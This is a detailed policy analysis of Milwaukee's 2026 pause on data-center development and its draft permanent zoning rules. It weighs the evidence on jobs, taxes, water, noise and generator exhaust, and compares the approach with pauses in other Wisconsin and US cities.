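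Milwaukee's four general criteria for special uses include nothing specific about water, electrical load or the low hum of cooling fans. The board could have added conditions, as planners did at Midtown, but it would have had to invent them for each project. Special-use review works much better once a city has written its standards, and writing them had taken a long time. By leaving only the planned-development route open, the council kept more freedom to reject projects in the meantime, because a planned development is a change in the law.

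### Heavy industrial land

Melody McCurtis, deputy director of the neighborhood organization Metcalfe Park Community Bridges, told the commission that building immediately on land zoned for heavy industry would disproportionately burden Black and Brown residents because of where that land is.

Milwaukee's geography supports her argument. The 30th Street Industrial Corridor, a strip of old factories along a rail line, runs through mostly Black neighborhoods on the north side, including the area around Metcalfe Park. The Menomonee Valley, another large industrial area, borders the heavily Latino near south side. Dimitrijevic told the zoning committee that the council had looked at regulating data centers by industrial district and found that the land was unevenly distributed. Jannene quoted her as saying, "Not every district in the city is the same."

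None of the quoted opponents answered McCurtis directly. Davis could have replied that enforceable limits on noise and exhaust would protect these neighborhoods wherever the buildings went, and Mambu Rasch could have replied that a hearing would let residents object. Both replies have some merit, but neither addresses McCurtis's concern that the burden would be concentrated in a few places.

The pause only postpones this problem. The draft permanent rules would confine data centers to Industrial Heavy districts. That would keep them out of most residential and commercial areas but steer them toward the land McCurtis was worried about. If the council keeps that restriction, the noise and exhaust standards will matter most to the people who live beside those districts.

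### How much is known about the effects

McCurtis also argued that the city should not approve development "when we don't know what the impact would be." Joel Roberts, a tech entrepreneur and doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, answered that several data centers already operated in the city and said, "We're smart. We can do this."

Both sides were partly right. There is good evidence about data centers in general, but the effects of a particular building depend on its cooling system, power demand and generators, and developers don't always disclose these. In September 2025 the City of Racine released water projections for Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant only after the environmental group Milwaukee Riverkeeper sued for them.

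The most thorough official study is *Data Centers in Virginia*, which the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, a research agency of Virginia's legislature, published in December 2024. Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. The agency used state and local records, site visits and interviews with companies, officials and residents. Most of the study's evidence comes from buildings much larger than any that planners expect in Milwaukee.

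### Jobs

The Virginia study found that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. Building one can employ about 1,500 workers at the peak. Most of the industry's economic benefit to the state came from construction.

That is one permanent job for every 5,000 square feet. Microsoft's first Mount Pleasant facility has nearly 550 workers in 1.2 million square feet, or one for about every 2,200. At these ratios, the 19,000-square-foot facility at Midtown would have had between four and nine permanent jobs. The ratios may not carry over exactly to such a small building, since keeping even one person on site at all hours takes more than four full-time workers, but the number would probably still have been small.

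The opponents' jobs argument is mostly about construction, which is what Building Advantage's members care about. Converting part of an old store takes much less construction work than building a campus.

The value of the permanent jobs depends on what else would use the property. The store at Midtown had been empty since 2016, so even four jobs would have been a gain. On scarce industrial land, a data center might displace a factory that would employ several times as many people.

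### Property tax and sales tax

Roberts told the commission that data centers would bring the city tax revenue. His example of an existing facility, the Potawatomi data center, doesn't support this argument, because it is on federal trust land and pays no property tax. Council President José Pérez was more cautious, urging planners to consider the possible fiscal benefits of data centers alongside their environmental harm and infrastructure costs.

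Virginia's experience explains why people expect a windfall. The state study found that the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five localities with mature data center markets. But much of that money comes from taxing the computers, which are worth far more than the building and which operators replace every few years.

Wisconsin has exempted computers from property tax for decades, and in 2024 it ended the tax on business personal property. A data center in Milwaukee would therefore pay property tax mainly on its land and building. If the city assessed those at $20 million, the owner would owe between $400,000 and $500,000 a year at a combined rate of a little over 2 percent. The city would get about a third of that, and the rest would go to the schools, the county and other taxing bodies.

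Sales tax could bring in a similar amount, at least at first. Milwaukee has had its own 2 percent sales tax since 2024, so customers who installed $20 million of servers in a colocation building could owe the city about $400,000. The city would collect the tax only when customers bought equipment, and state law restricts how it can spend the money.

Larger projects may pay much less in sales tax. Wisconsin exempts the equipment of certified data centers if the investment is at least $150 million in a county of Milwaukee's size. An ordinary colocation building might stay below this threshold, but an AI facility could reach it with only a few megawatts of computers because the hardware is expensive. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least 10 states were each losing more than $100 million a year to tax breaks for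 data centers.

Pérez's request was reasonable, and the answer is less obvious than either side suggested. A modest data center could bring the city more revenue than it costs, since it adds no schoolchildren and little traffic. But the amounts would be small for a city of Milwaukee's size, and Virginia's figures are a poor basis for estimating them.

### Water

A data center's water use depends more on its cooling system than on its size. Google's 2025 environmental report lists 2024 water consumption of about 1 billion gallons at the company's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, and about 10,000 gallons at its air-cooled site in Pflugerville, Texas. The Texas site is much smaller, but size alone can't account for a roughly 100,000-fold difference.

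Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023 while using 176 terawatt-hours of electricity, or just under 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. A 10-megawatt facility like the one at Midtown would use about 24,000 gallons a day at that rate, and might use 80,000 if it relied heavily on evaporative cooling. The developer's closed-loop system would have used less than five gallons a day, according to the developer.

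Even 80,000 gallons is less than 0.1 percent of the water Milwaukee's utility supplies from Lake Michigan on an ordinary day. Milwaukee has little reason to worry about a single data center's water use, unlike some desert cities.

Closed-loop cooling can also work for a very large campus. Racine projects that the first phase of Microsoft's campus will use up to 2.8 million gallons of water a year, or an average of about 7,700 a day. That is less than a 10-megawatt building with average American cooling would use, although demand on the hottest days would be much higher than the average.

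Closed-loop cooling saves water but usually takes more electricity, because mechanical chillers have to remove the heat that evaporation would have removed. Berkeley Lab estimated that generating the electricity for data centers consumed about 12 times as much water as the data centers did themselves. So a city rule that required closed loops would reduce local water use, but it could increase power demand and the water used at power plants.

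### Noise

The Virginia study described data centers as largely incompatible with residential areas because of their industrial scale, and found that about a third of the state's were near homes. The most common complaint was about a constant hum. It was generally not loud enough to damage hearing, but some neighbors said it affected their well-being. Ordinary noise limits can miss this hum because the usual way of measuring decibels gives little weight to low-frequency sound. The study suggested letting local governments require sound modeling before approval and set limits on low-frequency noise.

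Most of Virginia's data centers are much bigger than Milwaukee's, but small size protects neighbors less from noise than from other effects. In open air, sound from a compact source falls by about 20 decibels at ten times the distance. A site with 100 times as many identical fans is about 20 decibels louder at the same distance. So noise could be about as loud at a house 20 feet from a small data center as at a house 200 feet from one with 100 times the equipment. Walls and other buildings would change the result, but a small data center in a dense neighborhood can still disturb the people who live nearby.

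Alderman Robert Bauman said that people live 20 feet from Data Holdings without complaint. Because the distance is so short, his statement is useful evidence that a city can have a quiet data center beside houses if the operator designs it well and keeps the generators indoors. It does not show that every operator would take the same care without a rule.

Bauman used this example to object that the city was treating all data centers alike. "There are data centers and then there are data centers," he told the committee. The evidence on noise supports him, but it also suggests that floor area is a poor way to separate the harmless ones from the others. A sound limit at the property line would separate them more directly.

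### Exhaust from generators

Diesel backup generators emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and fine particles, which can harm the heart and lungs, but they rarely run. Federal rules generally allow an emergency engine to run up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, and without limit during an emergency. Many operators test for much less than 100 hours.

The Virginia study found that data centers produced less than 4 percent of nitrogen oxide emissions in Northern Virginia and 0.1 percent or less of particle emissions. It concluded that existing regulation largely limited the harm. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) modeled where the pollution goes and how it affects health, and reached a more worrying conclusion. It assumed that Virginia's data center generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow and estimated a health cost of $220 million to $300 million a year,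 spread across several states.

Both findings can be true, because a small share of a region's pollution can still harm many people. The second is less certain because it depends on the assumed emissions and on a chain of health estimates. Both come from a region with thousands of megawatts of data centers, so they are weak evidence about the effects of one small building.

A single building's emissions depend a good deal on its generator engines. Emergency generators of this size usually meet the federal Tier 2 standard, which allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. Ten megawatts of these generators, tested at full load for 20 hours a year, could emit up to about 1.3 metric tons of those pollutants annually. Engines that meet the stricter Tier 4 standard would emit about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide. For a city, 1.3 metric tons is not a large amount, but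 the exhaust would come out in one place, possibly close to bedroom windows. McCurtis's concern about location is most persuasive here, because neighborhoods near heavy industry often have dirtier air already.

### Does a pause deter investment?

Davis's association and Building Advantage both warned that the pause could drive investment away. Madison's chamber of commerce had made a similar objection to that city's pause. Government Technology reported that David Aguayo, the chamber's representative, warned that a year was too long and would affect the local technology environment.

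The pause had little immediate downside for Milwaukee because no large project was pending when the council voted and city planners did not expect one. Similarly, no data center company had approached Sheboygan when its council adopted a pause in August, according to The Business News.

The lack of an application doesn't prove that nobody was interested. Developers usually look at sites and ask about power long before they file anything, and a developer that reads about a moratorium may cross the city off its list without anyone ever hearing about the project. There is also real demand for urban sites. In Chicago, one developer has proposed putting a data center on several floors of a historic office building in the Loop, with backup generators on the roof.

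A small data center can also move to a suburb easily. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 120 miles per millisecond, so a site 20 miles from downtown adds only a fraction of a millisecond of delay, which most customers would not notice. Milwaukee could lose a few small projects to its neighbors, though the region would lose very little.

The council had an answer to this, which was that uncertainty deters investment too. Before the pause, a developer couldn't know which category staff would choose or whether a neighborhood dispute would stop the deal. Clear permanent rules would reduce that uncertainty, and a serious developer might prefer to wait a year for them. This argument depends on the council finishing on time. If the pause expires without new rules, developers will have lost a year and will still face the same uncertainty.

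The Data Holdings expansion is weak evidence either way. The pause did not deter Data Holdings, but the company already had a building, nearly full server rooms and planned-development zoning. A newcomer with none of these would have much less reason to invest.

The pause probably deterred little investment, and most of the projects it did deter would have been small. There is even less support for the wider claim that a halt on data centers makes other kinds of business wary of Milwaukee. The ordinance covers a single land use, and the city's earlier pause on vape shops was not widely seen as a threat to business in general.

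### What Wisconsin voters think

Dimitrijevic told the plan commission that the pause was about "listening to what the people wanted." Statewide polling supports her. The Marquette Law School Poll interviewed 891 registered voters in Wisconsin from August 12 to 20, 2026, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) reports that 67 percent favored "a ban on data center construction for at least a year" and 33 percent opposed it. Even among Republicans, 53 percent were in favor.

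The poll has also asked several times whether the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs. On October 20, *Wisconsin Voters Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election* (Martinez, 2026) reported the newest published figure, with 74 percent of respondents saying the costs outweigh the benefits. That figure evidently comes from the September survey, whose dates appear in *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%* (Conway, 2026).

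| Survey dates | All: costs outweigh benefits | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15–22, 2025 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| February 11–19, 2026 | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% |
| March 11–18, 2026 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% |
| July 8–16, 2026 | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% |
| August 12–20, 2026 | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% |
| September 16–23, 2026 | 74% | 57% | 83% | 90% |

Charles Franklin, the poll's director, called the jump between October and February one of the most sudden changes in opinion in the poll's 14 years (quoted in Marquette Today, *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll goes beyond election contests*, 2026). The fall from 78 to 74 percent in September is small enough to be due to chance.

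The Daily Reporter (2026) pointed out that the question's wording changed after the first survey. The October 2025 question mentioned that Microsoft had recently given up a data center after community opposition, and the later ones did not. If anything, that reminder would have made people more likely to choose costs, so the rise is probably real and may be slightly larger than measured.

The question is a less reliable guide to opinion about Milwaukee's ordinance. It referred to "several large data centers" in Wisconsin, so people were probably thinking of places like Mount Pleasant and Port Washington. The question about a ban gave no minimum size and mentioned no exceptions, whereas Milwaukee left a way for individual projects to go ahead. The survey was also statewide, and fewer than one in ten Wisconsin residents live in the city, so a sample of 891 voters would normally include too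 few Milwaukee voters for a reliable separate result.

Most voters also care more about other things. In August, 5 percent called data centers their most important issue and another 7 percent put them second, while 43 percent named inflation and the cost of living. Franklin called this a "real paradox," Martinez reported. A council member who voted for the pause had little to fear from voters, but few people were likely to choose a candidate because of the issue.

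## Writing the permanent rules

The draft permanent rules in council file 260142 would sort data centers by floor area. Small ones could open without a public hearing, mid-sized ones would need special permission, and large ones would need a Common Council vote. Dimitrijevic introduced the draft in the spring of 2026. The Zoning Code Technical Committee sent it to the City Plan Commission in June after a six-minute meeting, according to Hoodline's *Milwaukee Panel Slams the Brakes on Big Data Center Builds* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reporting.

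In July, Dimitrijevic produced a revised version, Substitute B, which changed where data centers could go. No newer draft has become public since the council adopted the pause in October. When Jannene wrote about the rules on November 9, the upper size limit was the same as in the summer.

### How size determines the review

Data centers of 20,000 square feet or less could open without a hearing if they used closed-loop cooling and followed the city's noise rules, Urban Milwaukee reported in July. This would be a limited use under the zoning code, meaning city staff would check the conditions without a vote.

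The cooling condition needs a tighter definition. Most liquid-cooled data centers have a closed loop, because the fluid that cools the servers circulates in sealed pipes. But in many buildings, the heat from that fluid goes to a tower that evaporates water. A developer could call such a system closed-loop and still use tens of thousands of gallons a day. If the council wants to save water, it would do better to limit water consumption directly. The City Attorney may also have to check whether a cooling rule is a condition on land use or a building standard, because Wisconsin has a uniform commercial building code that cities can't make stricter.

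Data centers between 20,001 and 60,000 square feet would need special-use approval from the Board of Zoning Appeals. The developer would have to submit a report by a Wisconsin-licensed engineer on expected noise and on annual and peak energy demand, and explain how the project would benefit the community.

These documents would give neighbors information they lacked at Midtown, but they might not give the board grounds to refuse a project. None of the published accounts mentions a maximum energy demand or a minimum community benefit. The board must approve an applicant who meets the ordinance's requirements, and a developer could meet a requirement to describe benefits by describing very small ones. The report would be much more useful to the board if the ordinance set limits to compare it with.

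The draft would prohibit data centers larger than 60,000 square feet unless the developer obtained zoning for that particular site. *Ban Large Data Centers and Regulate Smaller Ones in Milwaukee*, the petition in favor of the rules, called this an outright ban. The ordinary use tables would ban these data centers outright, but the council could still rezone land for a large project it liked. The petition also said smaller data centers would need public approval, but this is true only for those above 20,000 square feet.

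As under the pause, different rules would apply to a company that builds computing space to support its own offices or factory on the same property.

### From 2,400 sites to 600

The first version would have allowed data centers in every industrial district, and Urban Milwaukee put the number of potential sites at about 2,400. Hoodline and the petition described that version as covering only light and heavy industrial districts. Substitute B would allow data centers only in Industrial Heavy districts, with about 600 potential sites. These sites are only potential because factories and warehouses already occupy much of that land.

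Dimitrijevic said she made the change after talking to council members and advocacy groups and reviewing where the city's industrial land is. Some council districts have far more of it than others. Her own district, around the Bay View neighborhood, includes parts of the Harbor District and Port Milwaukee and ranked near the top under the first version.

Removing three-quarters of the sites does not necessarily spread the rest more evenly. Suppose a council district had 300 of the original 2,400 sites and 150 of the remaining 600. It would have half as many sites, but its share would have doubled from 12.5 to 25 percent. Milwaukee is likely to get only a handful of proposals, far fewer than 600, so a district's share of the sites is a better guide to where they would go than its number of sites. The published accounts do not break down the 600 sites by district, so the council should ask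 for that breakdown before it votes.

The change also doesn't address Melody McCurtis's objection about who lives near heavy industrial land, which Jannene reported two months after Substitute B. This land already allows foundries and other heavy industry, so a data center could be better for nearby residents than the alternatives, depending on how quiet it is and whether the land would otherwise have stayed empty.

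A minimum distance from homes would address her concern more directly than a choice of district. Linn Valley, a small city in Kansas, has drafted a rule that would keep data centers at least 500 feet from any home and large ones at least 1,000 feet, according to the City of Linn Valley's *Will these facilities be noisy?* page. That might leave very few sites in Milwaukee, because a circle with a radius of 500 feet covers about 18 acres and few places in the city have that much land without a house. A shorter distance, combined with a strict noise limit, would be more realistic.

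Limiting data centers to heavy industrial land also has a drawback, because it would rule out converting empty offices and stores elsewhere. The City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* page says the city is looking for ways to reuse such buildings as it rewrites its own rules. Milwaukee's council may reasonably prefer to keep generators out of shopping centers, but it would give up one of the few uses for buildings that can't attract other tenants.

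It isn't entirely clear whether the restriction applies to the smallest data centers. Urban Milwaukee has reported several times that the draft would not have stopped the Midtown facility because it was under 20,000 square feet. But in September, Jannene described the draft as limiting data centers to Industrial Heavy districts, with no exception for small ones. On that reading, the draft would have barred data centers of any size from shopping centers, and only the date of its application would have protected the Midtown facility. The final text should settle this, because Milwaukee is most likely to see small projects in existing buildings.

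### Local contracts, local workers and community meetings

Substitute B would also make every data center developer follow the city's contracting and hiring rules, if the City Attorney approves. These rules now apply only to developments that receive $1 million or more from the city. Certified small businesses must generally receive contracts worth at least 25 percent of a project's value, and unemployed or underemployed city residents must perform at least 40 percent of the construction hours.

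The aim makes sense, since construction provides most of a data center's jobs. If a $20 million building took 100,000 hours to construct, small businesses would receive at least $5 million in contracts and residents would work at least 40,000 of those hours, the equivalent of about 20 full-time jobs for a year.

The first figure becomes much harder to meet if the project's value includes the computers. With $150 million of AI servers, the same project would be worth $170 million, and small businesses would have to receive $42.5 million, more than twice the cost of the building. Few certified small businesses in Milwaukee are likely to sell AI servers on that scale. The city could avoid the problem by applying the 25 percent to construction costs alone.

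Requiring local hiring as a condition of a permit is legally harder than requiring it as a condition of a subsidy, because a developer who dislikes the city's terms can turn down the subsidy. An owner who only wants a permit gets no money in return for hiring local workers, so Milwaukee would have to show that its zoning power, which concerns how people use land, also lets it decide who does the construction work.

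Federal law is another obstacle. In 1983 the US Supreme Court let Boston require local hiring on city-funded construction projects because Boston was taking part in the market rather than regulating it. A year later the court considered Camden, New Jersey's rule reserving 40 percent of jobs on city construction projects for residents, the same percentage as in Milwaukee. The court ruled that the Constitution's protection for citizens of other states applied, so Camden would have to justify its preference. It said Camden's spending of its own funds was perhaps the crucial factor in the city's favor, but Milwaukee could not rely on that factor for an unsubsidized data center.

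The hiring requirement is most likely to work for buildings over 60,000 square feet, because their developers need the council's votes and may agree to hire locally to get them. The requirement would be hardest to defend for the smallest buildings, which are supposed to open without a vote if they meet fixed conditions. The council could put the requirement in a separate ordinance so that a lawsuit over hiring would not threaten the rules on size and location.

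Developers would also have to hold three community meetings together with the local council member. For a data center under 20,000 square feet, these meetings might be neighbors' only chance to ask questions before it opened.

The Midtown developer held three open houses, but opponents still called them inadequate because of the setting and the lack of information, according to the Milwaukee City Plan Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Requiring a certain number of meetings is therefore not enough. A more useful rule would specify what the developer must disclose beforehand, including the operator's name, the peak power demand and a noise study. It should also set a deadline for scheduling the meetings. Without a deadline, a council member who disliked a project could delay it by never agreeing to a date.

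### Four buildings under the draft

Four sizes that have come up in Milwaukee illustrate the effect of the tiers: 19,000 square feet at Midtown, 46,000 at the Potawatomi tribe's Data Holdings building, 59,000 for its proposed addition, and 105,000 for the building and addition together. This example assumes that all of them are on heavy industrial land, although neither site is known to be.

The 19,000-square-foot building could open without a hearing. Buildings of 46,000 and 59,000 square feet would go to the Board of Zoning Appeals. A 105,000-square-foot building would need site-specific zoning and a council vote.

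The appeals board would decide on the 59,000-square-foot project if the city counted only the addition, and the council would decide if it counted the whole building. Jannene reported in November that it was unclear how the city would apply the limit to an expansion. The choice makes little difference for this project, because the tribe's land already has site-specific zoning that only the council can amend, but it would matter a great deal to an owner in an ordinary industrial district.

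If the city counted each addition separately, an owner could build 20,000 square feet without a hearing, add another 20,000 three times, and end up with 80,000 square feet that nobody had voted on. Counting the total would prevent this, but an owner with 59,500 square feet would need a council vote even to add a 600-square-foot loading dock. The city could count the total but let each owner add a small amount, perhaps 10 percent, without a vote once every several years. It should also count neighboring buildings under the same ownership together, or developers could split one project into several.

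The drafters also have to decide what counts as floor area. The moratorium defines generators, fuel storage and cooling equipment as parts of a data center. If the permanent rules do the same, a developer who added a 2,000-square-foot generator room to a 19,000-square-foot building would have 21,000 square feet and need a hearing. If the generators were outside, the building would stay at 19,000 square feet and not need one. The draft would then give developers a reason to choose the noisier design, even though city planners had asked for the generators at Midtown to go indoors. Excluding indoor generator rooms from the total would fix this.

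### What floor area misses

Midtown is the only recent Milwaukee proposal with detailed public figures for power. Its developer, Trent Overhue, expected the computers to use about 7 megawatts and the whole project to use 9 to 10 with cooling, according to Urban Milwaukee's *It's Not a Data Center, Developer Says of Midtown Walmart Project*. He planned to use the old Walmart's 3 megawatts of electrical service and add 7 more, according to a report by WNOV 860 (2026), a Milwaukee radio station. That would be enough to cover the expected load, so a total of about 10 megawatts is probably right.

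Nine to 10 megawatts in 19,000 square feet is 474 to 526 watts per square foot. At that density, a 60,000-square-foot building would draw 28 to 32 megawatts, about as much as 24,000 homes. It could draw more, because a single rack of current AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts. The draft would let the appeals board approve a building that size without a council vote.

An ordinary colocation building draws much less. A reasonable assumption is that one the size of Data Holdings draws 3 to 5 megawatts, or about 65 to 110 watts per square foot. Applying both densities to all four sizes gives a wide range.

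| Floor area | Who would decide under the draft | Power at colocation density | Power at Midtown's density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 sq ft | City staff | 1–2 MW | 9–10 MW |
| 46,000 sq ft | Board of Zoning Appeals | 3–5 MW | 22–24 MW |
| 59,000 sq ft | Board of Zoning Appeals | 4–6 MW | 28–31 MW |
| 105,000 sq ft | Common Council | 7–11 MW | 50–55 MW |

The smallest building, full of AI servers, would draw about as much power, give off about as much heat, and need about as much backup generation as the largest one used for colocation. Yet the draft would let city staff approve the smallest building and require a council vote on the largest.

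Floor area still has some advantages. Anyone can check it from the building plans, and it rarely changes after construction. It also reflects some effects that matter to a city, such as how much industrial land a project takes from other employers and how large the building looks to neighbors. But cities have set different limits. Groton, Connecticut, bans data centers larger than 12,500 square feet, according to *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Milwaukee's upper limit is nearly five times as high.

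### Megawatts, noise and exhaust

The most practical improvement would be to add a limit in megawatts. Draft rules in Birmingham, Alabama, define a medium data center as one with 10,000 to 200,000 square feet "and/or" a demand of 1 to 30 megawatts, BirminghamWatch (2026) reported. The Midtown facility would have been medium on either measure. A 60,000-square-foot building with the same power density could be medium by floor area but slightly above 30 megawatts, and "and/or" does not make clear which measure would prevail. Milwaukee could avoid this ambiguity by applying whichever measure leads to the stricter review.

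A power limit has to specify what it covers. At Midtown, an 8-megawatt limit would have allowed the project if only the computers counted, and stopped it if cooling counted too. The city could use the maximum demand in the owner's agreement with We Energies, which covers the whole building and is fairly easy to check. That would work better than adding up the capacity of the power lines, which would double-count at many data centers because they have a second full connection in case the first fails. The limit should also apply after the data center opens. Otherwise an operator could get approval for ordinary racks and replace them a year later with AI racks, which use more power.

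Two 10-megawatt data centers can affect their neighbors very differently. One may have large, slow fans and keep its generators indoors, while the other has small, fast fans facing a row of bedrooms. Tanya Fonseca, the city's planning manager, told the zoning committee in October that planners were examining how noise and air quality could help distinguish data centers, Jannene reported. Lafayette Crump, the commissioner of city development, had told the plan commission in June that the focus should be on use, size and impact. The current draft covers use and size much better than impact.

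| Measure | What it captures | How to check it before construction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Bulk and land taken | Building plans | Poor guide to power, heat and noise |
| Megawatts | Electricity, heat and likely generator capacity | Utility agreement | Ignores the building's design |
| Noise at the property line | What neighbors hear | Computer modeling | Depends on the model's assumptions |
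| Generator emissions | Exhaust near homes | Engine ratings and test schedule | Hours of use in outages are unknown |

Noise is hard to use for deciding who reviews a project, because nobody can measure the noise of a building that does not exist yet. The developer would have to model it, and a favorable model could spare the project a hearing. Noise works better as a limit that every data center must meet, whoever approves it. City of Madison planners have proposed a similar rule, under which the developer of any data center over 10,000 square feet would have to submit a noise plan before construction showing that the building could comply with the city's limits. Madison would also raise its fines for repeated violations. This is sensible because a small daily fine would do little to deter a company running $100 million of servers.

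Milwaukee could enforce such a limit by withholding an occupancy permit until the building passes a test, but the rules should require another test once the building is close to full load. Data centers often fill up over several years, and a hall with a tenth of its servers running needs much less cooling than a full one.

A 30-megawatt building would need about three times the generator capacity of the Midtown facility, and with the same engines and test schedule it would emit about three times as much exhaust. The state Department of Natural Resources issues air permits, so the city may have limited power to set its own emission standards. The city could probably control where operators place generators and when they test them, which would help the closest neighbors most. It could also offer a simpler review to developers who chose cleaner engines.

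The city would probably do best to use floor area and megawatts to decide who reviews a project, and to apply firm limits on noise and generator testing to every project. This would also address Alderman Robert Bauman's objection that the city had been treating all data centers alike, because a quiet colocation building could win approval more easily than a loud AI facility of the same size.

### What the department has to deliver

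The Department of City Development is now responsible for the permanent rules, according to Jannene. It has to get them through the council by October 2027, when the pause expires, but in practice it needs to finish much earlier.

The pause took 81 days to go from announcement to final vote, so permanent rules on the same schedule would need a complete text by late July 2027. Another substantial revision could require a new public notice, which delayed the next planned hearing by 70 days in 2026. To allow for the same delay, the department should have its text ready by mid-May.

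Milwaukee could also do the easier parts first, which is how Chicago divided the work. Chicago's chief sustainability officer had until about November 9, 2026, to publish rules on air pollution permits and noise enforcement for data centers, while a task force has until March 15, 2027, to draft zoning and other changes, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

This approach could end Milwaukee's pause early, because the pause ends as soon as the zoning code defines and regulates data centers. A short zoning amendment about noise might meet that condition before the rules on size and location are ready. The council could avoid this by putting early noise limits in another part of the city's code, or by stating in the amendment that the pause continues.

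A six-month extension would move the deadline to April 2028, the month of the next city elections. Council members would then decide on the rules during their own campaigns, which could make compromise harder.

If the moratorium expires before the council adopts the new limits, a developer could file a complete application the next day for a 100,000-square-foot AI facility, which would draw about 50 megawatts at Midtown's density. The city would have to judge the application under the old categories, even if the new limits passed a week later.

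## How pauses in other cities were designed and how they ended

By the time Milwaukee's council voted in October 2026, at least 11 other local governments in Wisconsin had approved a pause on data centers. The Business News listed nine of them in August, omitting Madison and Manitowoc County. The most useful comparisons are Madison and Sheboygan, which are under the same state law as Milwaukee, and Minneapolis, Cleveland and Seattle, which are big cities in other states.

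None of the five is known to have permanent rules in force. Minneapolis came closest when its council passed rules nine days before the pause ended, but the mayor vetoed them and the pause expired with nothing to replace it.

### What each city paused

Madison's council approved its pause on January 13, 2026, a day after the city's Plan Commission took it up. The City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison*, a post by one of the sponsors, explained that staff would stop issuing zoning certificates to the data centers the pause covered. Every new use needs that certificate before it can occupy land or a building, and developers need it to get a building permit.

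Sheboygan, a smaller city on Lake Michigan north of Port Washington, unanimously adopted its pause in mid-July. As introduced in May, the City of Sheboygan's *Ordinance 1-26-27* (2026) relied on section 62.23(7)(am), the state's general grant of zoning power, which is part of the same law Milwaukee appears to have used.

Minneapolis passed an interim ordinance, which Minnesota law generally allows for up to a year while a city studies its zoning. Cleveland and Seattle used emergency ordinances so their pauses could take effect quickly.

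Seattle passed an emergency moratorium in June, after four companies had asked the city-owned electric utility about powering five data centers. Together, the data centers could have drawn up to 369 megawatts, according to Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. The ordinance took effect immediately and the city had 60 days to hold a public hearing, whereas Milwaukee had to hold its hearing before the vote.

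| City | Legal basis | Size threshold | Length | Main exemptions | Work during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | Zoning amendment | None | Up to 1 year from October 2026 | Accessory uses; planned developments | Write permanent rules |
| Madison | Zoning ordinance | Over 10,000 sq ft | To January 24, 2027 | Accessory uses | Define data centers; draft zoning standards |
| Sheboygan (as introduced) | State zoning statute | 10,000 sq ft | 12 months | Accessory uses; earlier applications; public safety facilities | Draft an ordinance |
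| Minneapolis | Interim ordinance | None outside downtown | To November 21, 2026 | Downtown projects under 350,000 sq ft | Update zoning; publish a report on impacts |
| Cleveland | Emergency ordinance | None | 3 months, to October 16, 2026, plus up to 3 | Accessory uses | Draft rules with a working group |
| Seattle | Emergency ordinance | Over 20 megavolt-amperes | Extendable by 6 months | Smaller facilities | Study the grid, water, rates, land use, jobs and health |

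Seattle's threshold of 20 megavolt-amperes equals slightly less than 20 megawatts for a typical data center. A power-based limit is easier for Seattle than for Milwaukee because Seattle owns its utility and hears from large customers before they apply for a permit. Councilmember Eddie Lin said the limit would protect smaller colocation buildings that serve 911 call centers, hospitals and universities.

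The thresholds would have mattered for a project like the one at Midtown, which had 19,000 square feet and needed 9 to 10 megawatts. The pauses in Madison, Sheboygan and Cleveland would probably have stopped it, but Seattle's would not. In Minneapolis, the outcome would have depended on the project's address.

### Minneapolis: rules passed, then vetoed

The Minneapolis council voted 7 to 5 for a six-month pause that began in May 2026. The pause exempted a downtown area bounded by two interstate highways, Plymouth Avenue and the Mississippi River (Daily Planet DC, 2026).

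The exemption was meant to help fill empty offices. In MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium*, Adam Duininck, head of the Minneapolis Downtown Council, a business group, said that one or two floors of computers could help an owner find new uses for a vacant tower. He was talking about facilities of 10 or 20 megawatts. His interviewer mentioned a downtown building that had sold for about eight times what it would have fetched without its upgraded data center. That sale is a poor guide to other towers because, as Duininck explained, the building's original designers had planned for a data center around 1980.

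Minneapolis city staff used the pause to study other cities' rules and how data centers affect taxes, the environment and the power grid. The council then had several versions of the regulations to choose from, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on data center regulations* (2026). Staff proposed allowing new data centers only downtown, with at most 175,000 square feet of server space. The planning commission wanted a limit of 50,000 square feet and a council vote on every project.

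On November 9, a council committee unanimously backed a compromise of 150,000 square feet. Data centers would have to share existing downtown buildings with other uses, and those with more than 50,000 square feet of server space would have to join a renewable energy program. Attempts to ban data centers or require a council vote on each one failed 6 to 6, with council member Jamison Whiting absent.

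Three days later, the council added the requirement for a vote on each project and passed the ordinance 7 to 6. MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (2026) lists Whiting among the seven who voted for it. Council member Aurin Chowdhury argued that voting on each project would let the city keep up with a changing industry and consider each data center's purpose, such as AI surveillance.

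Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the council's data center ordinance on November 19. He objected to the case-by-case votes and to limiting data centers to existing buildings in two downtown zoning districts, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis mayor vetoes council’s data center ordinance* (2026). He said the ordinance would result in a "de facto ban," but that he would sign the version his staff had written.

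Frey's prediction was plausible but not certain. Several of the seven members who voted for the ordinance would have preferred a ban, but if the six who voted against the ordinance had supported a particular data center, its developer would have needed only one more vote.

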